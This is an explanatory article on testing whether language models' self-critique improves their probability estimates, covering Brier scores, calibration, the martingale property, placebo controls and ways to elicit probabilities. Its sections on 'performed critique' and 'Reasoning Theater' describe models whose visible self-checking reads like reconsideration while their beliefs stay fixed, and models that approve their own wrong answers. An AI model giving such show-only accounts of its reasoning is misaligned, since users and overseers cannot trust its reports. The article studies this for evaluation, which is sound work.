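# Scoring how language models revise probabilities after self-critique

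## Self-critique and the before-and-after test

Self-critique is text in which a large language model looks for faults in its own earlier answer or forecast. Usually the model answers, a user or a piece of software tells it to criticise the answer, and it then revises. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback to improve a model's output, treats this as the simplest feedback loop of this kind. According to the survey, Madaan and colleagues formalised the loop in 2023 as Self-Refine. They built on earlier work by Bai and colleagues showing that models can judge outputs against written principles.

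The before-and-after test checks whether self-critique improves a model's probability estimates. The model states a probability for a claim, criticises its own reasoning, and then gives a new probability for the same claim. Once the claim is known to be true or false, a scoring formula shows which probability was better.

### Where models criticise themselves

Self-critique is commonly used for answer checking, in which a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is right. In an experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

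Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had models forecast real events, critique the reasoning behind a set of forecasts that included their own, and then forecast again.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also criticise themselves without being asked. Their working contains many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into types of reflection, from a quick re-check to a diagnosis of what went wrong.

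All these uses share a problem that the 2026 survey calls circularity. The critic and the writer are the same model, so they have the same blind spots. If the model lacks a fact, rereading its own answer will not supply it.

### Why the text is weak evidence

A model can correctly identify a fault in its work and still repeat it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions like those psychologists use, where the obvious answer is wrong. When a question broke the rules, the model had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. Of the 120 initial failures the researchers could classify, 97 were followed by a second failure of the same kind. The share of valid questions still rose from 23% to 44%. The researchers attribute this rise largely to chance, since a model given another attempt will sometimes produce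 a valid question whether or not it understood the fault.

Long stretches of self-checking may also come after a model has settled on its answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that over 90% of reflections in eight reasoning models left the earlier answer unchanged. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on two large models. On easy questions, the probes could identify the final answer well before a reader of the text could. But visible turning points, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in belief, which is a reason not to dismiss the text altogether.

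The wording of a critique is weak evidence of real reconsideration, which is critique whose content affects the model's probability in a way that tracks whether the claim is true. A performed critique reads like reconsideration but leaves the probability unchanged regardless of any faults, or changes it in a way unrelated to the truth. Both terms describe what happens to the probability, not whether the model has experiences or intentions.

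### The numbers

The model gives a probability for one fixed claim before the critique, written p0, and a revised probability for the same claim afterwards, written p1. If the probability rises from 60% to 75%, p0 is 0.60 and p1 is 0.75.

A before-and-after test should compare a model's probabilities for the same answer. Many studies ask a model how confident it is in its current answer, which may change after self-critique. Suppose a model gives answer A with 60% confidence, criticises it, and switches to answer B with 80% confidence. Its reported confidence has risen by 20 points, but its probability for A has fallen from 60% to at most 20%. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between a model's confidence before it reasons, which can only concern its chance of solving the question, and its confidence afterwards, which concerns the particular answer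 it gave.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. If it gives 70% to each of ten claims and seven turn out true, it is calibrated on those ten. But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model that is right 70% of the time could give 70% to every answer and look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

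That model lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim has the higher probability. If a model gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two true claims, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two false ones, the true claim has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would average 0.5.

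The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as a reference point, the score of a forecaster who always says 50%.

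The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. (A later section gives the proof.) A model whose actual probability is 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1.0. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. It gives the same model an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so it would reward overstatement.

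### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Fix a claim that will turn out clearly true or clearly false, and keep its wording the same throughout.
2. Ask the model for its probability, p0, and record it.
3. Have the model write a critique of its own reasoning.
4. Ask for the probability of the same claim again. This is p1.
5. When the truth is known, work out the Brier score of both numbers. The first score minus the second is the score gain, and a positive gain means the revision helped.
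6. Do this for many claims, and compare the results with controls.

Two main controls test whether the content of a critique improves the model's probabilities. In one, the model gets the question a second time with no critique in between. In the other, it receives a placebo critique, which looks like a real one but has no bearing on the claim, such as remarks on the style of its earlier reasoning. If probabilities improve just as much under the controls, the content of the real critique did not produce the improvement.

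In an example from *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), forecasting agents estimated the probability that the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "Nervous" during an appearance on the American television show *Saturday Night Live* on October 18, 2025. One agent gave 0.68, citing her use of the word in a recent interview. Another gave 0.22, arguing that she was unlikely to say one particular word in a short window and that the evidence for it was indirect.

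In the original study, the agents went on to share arguments. In a before-and-after test, the first agent would instead work alone, starting from its p0 of 0.68. It might write a critique, notice on its own that the interview shows that Carpenter knows the word but not that it will come up on air, and lower its probability to 0.40. Carpenter did not say the word, so the first probability scores 0.46 and the revised one 0.16, a gain of 0.30.

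In the controls, again with invented figures, the agent's probability is 0.63 when it is asked a second time with no critique and 0.55 after a placebo critique. Nearly half of the drop from 0.68 to 0.40 would then have happened without any relevant criticism.

The wording of the prompt can also cause this kind of drop. A prompt in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) asks a model for an answer, then for critical reflection, and then for a confidence level, with the instruction "if your reasoning has a weak link, your confidence must drop". A model that follows this instruction will lower its confidence after finding any fault, even a trivial one. Because the prompt asks for a confidence level only once, after the reflection, a reader cannot tell how far it dropped.

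### Four patterns, and what one question can show

Self-critique on a single question can have four results, depending on whether the probability moved and whether the score improved. Each result is consistent with both real reconsideration and a critique performed for show. The table shows four possible revisions for the *Saturday Night Live* question, which had a first probability of 0.68 and a first score of 0.46.

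| Pattern | Revised probability | New score | If the model reconsidered | If the critique was performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, better score | 0.40 | 0.16 | It found the weakness in the interview evidence | It lowers its number after any criticism |
| Moved, no better | 0.80 | 0.64 | It found a sound reason to expect the word, and the outcome went the other way | It argued itself further into its first view |
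| Hardly moved, slightly better | 0.66 | 0.44 | It found a small fault | The number wobbled |
| Hardly moved, no better | 0.68 | 0.46 | It looked and found nothing that called for a change | It keeps its number whatever the critique contains |

"Hardly moved" has to allow for some wobble, because models rarely give exactly the same probability twice. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news articles sway forecasts, the researchers ran a small model's forecasting pipeline twice on the same material and found an average difference of 0.06. A shift from 0.68 to 0.66 is well inside that. (If the number does not move at all, the score cannot change either.)

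Luck is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the agent had excellent reasons to go from 0.68 to 0.40. It still gives a 40% chance that the singer says the word, and if that happens, the revision worsens the score from 0.10 to 0.36. A poorly reasoned revision can likewise improve the score by luck. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 forecasting runs on 30 live questions by hand. Runs with faulty reasoning reached the right outcome about as often as runs in which they found no fault.

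Knowing the reasons behind a revision does not fully solve this. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) note in *Martingale Score* that when an update agrees with the model's earlier view, it is hard to tell from a single example whether the update is justified or biased. Performed critique is also hard to identify from one example, because it is defined by what the model does "whatever faults there are", and one question offers only one set of faults. To see whether the probability responds to the faults, a tester needs some claims where the first reasoning was bad and others where it was fine.

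A model can score well over many questions and still revise its probabilities too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the model with the best Brier score overreacted to the evidence it received. This is a reason to measure the size of the revisions as well as score the final probabilities.

### How far researchers have carried it out

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole procedure with controls. Its parts exist separately.

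Schneider and Schramm come closest to testing the full sequence. They used 202 questions with known outcomes from a forecasting tournament, and groups of three models drawn from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The groups closest to self-critique were three copies of one model with the same information. Their log loss, another proper scoring rule where lower is better, rose from 0.525 to 0.545 after the critique, a change that could be due to chance. Groups of three different models with shared information improved from 0.501 to 0.481. But each model saw two other forecasts, and no group was asked again without a critique, so the study cannot isolate the effect of self-critique.

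Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied self-critique itself in *CritiCal*, measuring confidence before it and after each of five rounds. Calibration became worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics. The direction of the change in confidence seemed to depend on the model, as Llama's confidence fell across the benchmarks and Qwen's rose. This is roughly what would happen if the models were only imitating critique, but it isn't proof, because the models could change their answers along with their confidence and the study had no placebo.

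Other studies compare estimates before and after a step other than self-critique. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence stated after answering is modestly better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares confidence before and after advice from another model, and finds that models give opposing advice too much weight. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) studies discussion between models, and includes a useful control in which each model sees the others' estimates but does not discuss them.

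Placebos are rarer, but some related work uses them. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code-writing models feedback on their failed programs. The models had four attempts at each task with the real error information, and four with a placebo that had the same layout but left out the relevant content. Out of 40 hard cases, the models passed the screening tests in 10 with the real feedback and in 12 with the placebo. İşcan does not conclude that the two are equivalent, and the outcome was pass or fail, with no probabilities to score.

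## How much critique should change a probability

Self-critique usually brings in no new facts, because the model rereads its reasoning with the same training and documents as before. In Bayesian theory, the standard account of how evidence should change probabilities, an ideal reasoner would therefore keep its original probability. But real reasoners make mistakes and miss conclusions that follow from what they know, so they can learn something by thinking further.

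### The ideal reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner changes its probability for a claim when it learns something, and Bayes' theorem sets the size of the change. The reasoner multiplies the claim's odds (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. At 60%, the odds are 1.5. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true doubles the odds to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

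The theory also requires the reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. By the laws of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of any mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2.

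A critique that only draws out consequences would not change an ideal reasoner's probability. In the *Saturday Night Live* example, an ideal reasoner would have allowed for the weakness of the interview evidence in its first probability, so p1 would equal p0.

### What thinking can add

No person or machine is logically omniscient, and trying to be would often waste effort. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the standard theory of personal probability, the person betting would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposes a weaker requirement, that a person's probabilities be coherent only across the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out. A calculation rules out some of these possibilities, so it can change a probability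 much as an observation does.

The statistician I. J. Good had discussed the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, such as a chess player's estimate of a position during analysis.

Thinking can't settle every kind of question. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't seen. If the output depends on a coin toss we missed, no amount of thought will tell us how the coin landed. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, we could find the answer by reasoning alone.

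Most forecasting questions mix the two. A critique cannot reveal what a singer will say next Saturday, but it can correct the weight that the forecaster gave to an interview. Whether a large revision is reasonable therefore depends on the claim. A model that rechecks a multiplication may rightly go from 60% to almost 0% or 100%. If it revises a forecast of a future event that much without new information, it has probably gone too far.

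*Logical Induction* also describes how a reasoner could hold sensible probabilities before it finishes a calculation. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents is a probability of 60%. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that runs in reasonable time can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. A reasoner that meets this standard learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, as long as it has no quick way to compute the digit. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet the standard but calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

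### The martingale property

A reasoner's probability before a critique should equal the probability it expects to have, on average, afterward. This is called the martingale property. The reasoner can expect to learn from the critique, but it should not expect its probability to rise or fall on average.

To derive it, let T be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The probability of the claim is then the expected value of T. Suppose that the critique can have several results, r1, r2 and so on, and that the reasoner gives them the probabilities q1, q2 and so on. The law of total expectation states that an overall average equals the average within each group, weighted by the size of the group. Here that means:

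E[T] = q1 × E[T | r1] + q2 × E[T | r2] + …

The left side is p0. On the right, E[T | r1] is the revised probability the reasoner would hold after result r1, and likewise for the other results. The right side is therefore the expected value of p1, so p0 = E[p1].

For example, a model at 60% might have an even chance of ending at 80% or at 40%. The average is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The table shows how this could happen over 100 claims, all with a first probability of 60%.

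| Result of the critique | True claims | False claims | All claims | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Fault found | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% (average) |

If the model instead assigned a 75% chance to ending at 80% and a 25% chance to ending at 40%, its expected final probability would be 70%. It should then move to 70% before writing any critique.

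This derivation has a gap, because the law of total expectation belongs to a theory that assumes logical omniscience, and an omniscient reasoner would not need the critique. Garrabrant and colleagues partly fill the gap with a theorem they call "No Expected Net Update", which shows that when reasoners learn by thinking for longer, their present probabilities come to match the ones they expect to hold later. But the theorem guarantees this only in the long run, and the paper gives no useful bound on how long that takes. For a language model, the martingale property is a standard to aim at, and nobody has proved that any model meets it.

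He and colleagues turn the property into a measurement, the Martingale Score, by checking whether first probabilities predict the revisions. However, the property is about what the reasoner itself expects, while a tester sees averages over many questions. Suppose a model gives 90% to claims that are true only 75% of the time, and a good critique brings most of them down to about 75%. The tester could have predicted the fall, but the revision was still an improvement because the first probabilities were too high.

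### Small moves and no moves

A sound critique can leave a probability unchanged. Two faults may cancel out because one made the claim look too likely and the other made it look too unlikely. A fault may be in a step that the conclusion didn't depend on. Or true and false claims may pass a check equally often, so passing it is no evidence either way.

Frequent small moves in one direction can be rational too. The martingale property requires the expected change in a forecast to be zero, since a forecaster who expects a rise on average should already have made it. Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely, because many small rises can balance a few large falls.

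In the answer-checking experiment described earlier, a model approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Suppose those rates hold for a batch of answers to which the model assigns a 60% probability of being correct. It will approve 86 out of 100. By Bayes' theorem, each approval should raise the probability to 68%, and each rejection should lower it to 9%. A rational user of these verdicts would therefore revise upwards about six times as often as downwards, and the average probability would still be 60%.

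The same lean appears whenever a forecaster is not at 50%. Someone who gives a claim 60% and is about to learn the truth should expect to go up to 100% six times out of ten, and down to 0% the other four. Partial information usually pulls the same way, though less strongly. (Questions with a deadline have a lean of their own. If a volcano has a 12% chance of erupting this year, each quiet month should lower the figure by about a point, while an eruption would send it to 100%. This hardly matters in a before-and-after test, where the two probabilities are minutes apart.)

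The formula that He and colleagues give for the property requires only that the average change be zero. It is correctly weaker than their informal version, in which they describe the direction of an update as something that should not be predictable. A tester who only counts how often a model moves towards its first view could find bias where there is none.

### When the critic shares the author's blind spots

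How far a critic's approval should move a probability depends on how often the critic approves wrong answers. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) derives an upper limit on the evidence an approval can supply. If a critic approves 99% of wrong answers, its approval supplies at most 0.014 bits of evidence, which would raise a probability of 60% to only 60.2%. If it approves 65% of wrong answers, its approval could raise 60% to at most about 70%.

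Brilliant's main argument is about repeating the critique. Imagine a hidden variable, Z, that records which kinds of question a family of models tends to get wrong. The argument assumes that once we know the answer and Z, the critic's verdict tells us nothing more about whether the answer is correct. Write T for whether the answer is correct, S for the verdict and A for the answer. The claim is then:

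I(T; S | A) ≤ I(T; Z | A)

The left side is the amount of information the verdict gives about correctness to someone who has already seen the answer, and the right side is the amount Z would give. By assumption, the verdict and Z together give exactly as much information as Z alone. The verdict alone can't give more than the two together, so it can't give more than Z.

The same steps work if S stands for ten verdicts instead of one, so ten rounds of critique have the same ceiling as a single round. The model in the table above rightly goes from 60% to 80% when its critique finds no fault. If it treated two more clean critiques as fresh evidence of equal strength, it would go to 91% and then to 97%. But if the later rounds merely repeat the first one's verdict, it should stay at 80%.

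The proof is valid, but its assumptions are strong, as Brilliant acknowledges. The critic sees the question as well as the answer, and may be able to check one against the other. For example, multiplying the factors of a large number is much easier than finding them, so a model can catch its own factoring error. Random slips are also unlikely to recur on a second attempt. In such cases the verdict carries information that did not come through Z, and the ceiling no longer holds. The argument applies better when the model lacks a fact or has it wrong, because it then has nothing to check its answer against.

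The ceiling might also be so high that a very informative critic could stay under it, if Z reveals a great deal about which answers are wrong. Brilliant does not measure the ceiling for any real model. And because Z is hidden, a researcher could define it after the fact to explain any pattern of failures, which would make the theorem true but useless for prediction. To avoid this, Brilliant proposes fixing Z in advance, for instance with an existing list of 17 error types drawn from 83 models. For repeated critiques, the assumption has to hold for all the verdicts together, and it could fail even if it held for each one separately.

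Brilliant cites Tsui, who found that 14 models failed to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time on average, although they could correct the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Adding the word "Wait" to the models' reasoning cut this blind spot by 89.3%. The models had the knowledge they needed but weren't using it, so a ceiling on information can't explain these failures, and a better prompt might fix them.

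There is direct evidence that a model checking an answer tends to repeat the errors it made when answering. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a new conversation that did not identify which model had written each answer. After controlling for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, the researchers found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The judge could not see the original reasoning, so the effect can't come only from a model sticking to an argument it has just made.

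*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as solvers and as checkers. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked itself.

A second model is not fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, approval from another model may therefore become weaker evidence than it seems.

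### Whether these norms apply to language models

So far this section has assumed that a language model ought to revise its probabilities in a certain way, which some philosophers doubt. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because norms of rationality apply to people and this person breaks them, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it.

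Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms apply depends on what a model's internal states are for. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false one is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match its training data, which is full of contradictions, so it need not be consistent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give its states a new purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model may have beliefs, and that these ought to be coherent at any one time.

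They support this with an argument based on the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 60% to rain and also 60% to no rain. Whether or not it rains, the two squared errors add up to 0.52. If the model had given 50% to each, they would add up to 0.50. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, which is a reason to prefer coherent probabilities when the goal is accuracy.

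They do not extend this to changes over time, which are what a before-and-after test measures. Bayesian revision is a response to evidence, and they see no clear sense in which present language models have evidence, since the models do not perceive the world. Engineers can change a model's beliefs by editing it or training it further, but those changes come from outside the model. They therefore conclude that the norms of revision do not yet apply, even to models trained for truthfulness.

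He et al. use "belief" loosely, to mean the confidence that a model's output expresses, and leave open whether models believe things as people do. They are concerned that unjustified confidence misleads users, which it can do whatever happens inside the model.

The case against norms of revision also doesn't apply neatly to self-critique, because a critique only adds text for the same model to read, whereas editing and retraining change the model itself. If a calculation can inform a limited reasoner, as Hacking and Good thought, then the result of a check could reasonably count as the evidence that Hofweber and colleagues find missing. Not every critique would count, though, since a model can write one without checking anything.

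The test can be run whether or not the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also describe a thinner sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. A forecasting model is supposed to give probabilities that people can use. Suppose its 70% forecasts fall to 60% on average after critique, and the lower figures prove more accurate. A user who knows this can read every 70% as 60% and skip the critique. The first probabilities left out a correction that the user could predict, which is a defect in a forecasting tool.

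## Obtaining the two probabilities

A before-and-after test requires two probabilities for the same claim, and any difference between them should come only from the critique. The probabilities can also differ because the claim was reworded, the model saw its first number, the values were rounded, or the model's output varied randomly between calls. A tester can design the test to remove most of these effects and measure the rest.

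### Fixing the claim

A critique can change the model's answer, so the tester should write out the claim with the original answer in it, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and ask about that sentence before and after the critique, even if the model has since switched to Canberra. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* did the equivalent by tracking confidence in the option the model chose first, whichever option it chose in the end.

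With multiple-choice questions, the tester can record a probability for every option. If a model goes from 60% on A, 30% on B and 10% on C to 20%, 70% and 10%, the record shows that B gained everything A lost. Open questions have no list of options, so the critique may produce a new answer that the tester has no initial probability for. The tester can still obtain one by asking the model, in a separate call without the critique, what probability it gives to that answer, because the model keeps no memory between calls.

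The tester should also ask about the same claim before and after the critique, rather than switching to its negation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) shows that GPT-5.1's probabilities for a claim and its negation do not reliably add up to 100%. A tester who first asks whether a bill will pass, and after the critique asks whether it will fail, could therefore record a revision that never happened.

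A test of self-critique should also measure p0 after the model has answered, as the probability that that answer is correct. Suppose a model solves half the problems of some type. Before it starts on one, 50% is a sensible figure. Once it has written an answer that checks out, 90% may be sensible, even before any critique. If p0 were taken before the answer, this rise would look like an effect of the critique. Finlay and colleagues train the probabilities given before and after answering against different targets, because they measure different things.

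### Choosing how to read the probability

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model and any claim, including a one-off future event, and the stated number is what a user would see. But it may be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated numbers with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, for four models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated numbers and between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities.

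Token probabilities come from inside the model. A language model writes in small units of text, or tokens, and before writing each one it gives every possible token a score. If the answer must be "a" or "b", the tester can read the scores of those two letters, xa and xb, just before the model writes one of them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a = exp(xa/τ) / (exp(xa/τ) + exp(xb/τ))

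Raising the constant τ, or temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. The tester chooses τ using a separate set of questions, so that the probabilities match how often the answers are right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* uses a τ of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. If the score of "a" is 3.3 higher than the score of "b", the probability of "a" is 96% with τ at 1 and 73% with τ at 3.3. p0 and p1 need the same τ, because changing it between them would by itself change the revision score.

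Token probabilities aren't rounded, but they suit only short answers and aren't available for many commercial models. They also stop being informative once the model has written its conclusion, because it then only has to copy that conclusion. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports signs of this in GPT-4.1 mini. In about three-quarters of calls with one answer format, the model appeared to draft its numbers in prose and then copy them, and the token probabilities at the first copied number showed almost no uncertainty. A critique that ends "so the answer is probably b" could make p1 uninformative in the same way.

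A tester can also ask the model the question many times and count how often it gives answer A. This method doesn't require the model to state a number or the tester to have access to the model's scores. However, it measures how consistently the model answers, which can differ from how probable the model considers the answer. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and must say yes or no will say yes every time, which gives a frequency of 100%. The method is also imprecise. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

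Finally, a second model can read the text and estimate how confident the writer is. This works on old transcripts where nobody asked for a probability. But if the critique was only performed, the second model would probably report a change that didn't happen. Jhang cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found a gap between how confident models' explanations seem to users and the models' internal probabilities.

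For most tests, the stated number is the best choice, with token probabilities as a check where the answers are short. (Whether the stated number matches what the model does is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Keeping the first number out of sight

A model's second probability may stay close to its first if the first is still in its context. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that an arbitrary number in a prompt shifts a model's later estimates towards it. Models with low confidence are more susceptible, even when they are accurate.

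Seeing its own earlier answer similarly makes a model more likely to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and could then revise its choice. Some prompts showed the model its first answer, and others replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 points, although it added no new information. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

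The researchers hid an answer, not a probability, so a visible probability could influence the model more or less than a visible answer did. Either way, asking for p0 and p1 in separate calls easily avoids this influence. But a new call containing only the claim omits the critique. Adding the critique alone may not be enough either, because "step 2 is weak" means little without step 2.

The tester branches the conversation so that the model doesn't see p0 when it gives p1. The tester saves the model's original reasoning and starts two calls from it, one to ask for p0 and one to ask for a critique. A third call contains the reasoning and the critique, as a single conversation would, and asks for p1. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used separate conversations for a similar reason in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one and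 for a medical decision in another, because stating a belief can influence what people do next.

The text can still reveal the number, for instance if the reasoning ends with "I'd put this at 70%". The prompts should ask the model not to give a probability for the claim, and the tester should delete any it gives anyway. Other figures, such as how often similar bills have passed, can stay because a critique may need them.

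Telling the model that someone else wrote the reasoning would also reduce its tendency to stick with its earlier answer. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). But the test would no longer measure self-critique, and Tsui's results suggest that models handle others' errors differently from their own.

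Reasoning models may criticise themselves in their working before they state p0, so p0 would already include the effect of a critique. The tester should switch this working off, or set it to the lowest level, for the calls that ask for a number. The opposite mistake is to compare a p0 given without any reasoning with a p1 that follows a page of text. In a small trial with two OpenAI models, Jhang found that a few sentences of reasoning before the number made the models better at distinguishing evidence for a claim from evidence against it. With branching, p0 also follows written reasoning, so both probabilities get this advantage.

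In everyday use, the first probability usually remains in the model's context when it gives the second. To test how a model revises under those conditions, a tester can run one version with the first probability in context and one without it, then compare the results to see how much its presence affects the revision.

### Rounding and answers of 0% or 100%

Stated probabilities cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most frequent made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

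This is a serious problem for a test of revision. A model that moves from 93% to 96% may report 95% both times, and the test will record no change. If the model first reports 100%, a critique that supports the claim cannot raise the number. A critique that finds a fault can lower it, but by Bayes' theorem no evidence should move a probability of exactly 100%, so there is no correct size for the drop.

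Changing the scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that all the models' confidence was more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the 100-point scale. Their measure, a ratio that equals 1 when a model's confidence reflects everything its answers show it can tell apart, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 20-step scale cannot show revisions smaller than five percentage points, but this matters less than it seems to, since about nine in ten replies on the 100-point scale were already multiples of five. Unusual ranges backfired. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang tested single confidence ratings, so nobody knows yet whether the shorter scale also improves the measurement of changes.

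It also helps to choose harder claims. For the latitude questions, the researchers aimed for about 75% accuracy. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the researchers reduced the gap between the right and wrong latitudes from 50% of the correct value to 6.25%. A tester can similarly run a trial and replace claims that nearly always get 0% or 100%. The results should include any extreme answers from the main test and report how many there were, because dropping them would hide the model's most overconfident mistakes.

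### One estimate or five

Another remedy is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang tested this in the most detailed study so far of how a question's form affects probability changes. The study used 240 premise-hypothesis pairs, with a short image caption as each premise. Each pair came with one sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival weakens that conclusion.

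Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a specific combination of model, settings and calling method. Two of them, both small models run locally, answered all 240 pairs, and the other 13 answered 120 of them. Jhang gave the model the premise and asked how likely the hypothesis was, then added the new sentence and asked again in a separate call with no memory of the first. The model gave a single probability in half the calls and five in the other half. Each of the five came with a weight for how likely that estimate was to be right, and Jhang took the weighted average.

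The table shows the results for seven configurations. "Extreme answers" are those of 5% or below, or 95% or above. "Shift" is the average change, in percentage points, in the direction the new sentence should push the probability.

| Configuration | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Shift, one estimate | Shift, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
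| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

In all 15 configurations, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average. Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in every configuration, but it also made the shift much smaller for the two small local models and slightly smaller for most of the larger ones.

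Asking for five estimates instead of one also revealed changes that rounding had probably hidden. With one estimate, OLMo-2 gave the same number before and after 29% of the new sentences. With five, this almost never happened, but the share of changes in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to about 40%, which means that many of the newly revealed changes were no better than noise.

The measured shift also depends on how the tester combines the five estimates. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight shifted most, the weighted average less, and the plain average least. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain average shifted 5.9 points less than a single estimate, while the highest-weighted estimate shifted 1.7 points more. Jhang thought of this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

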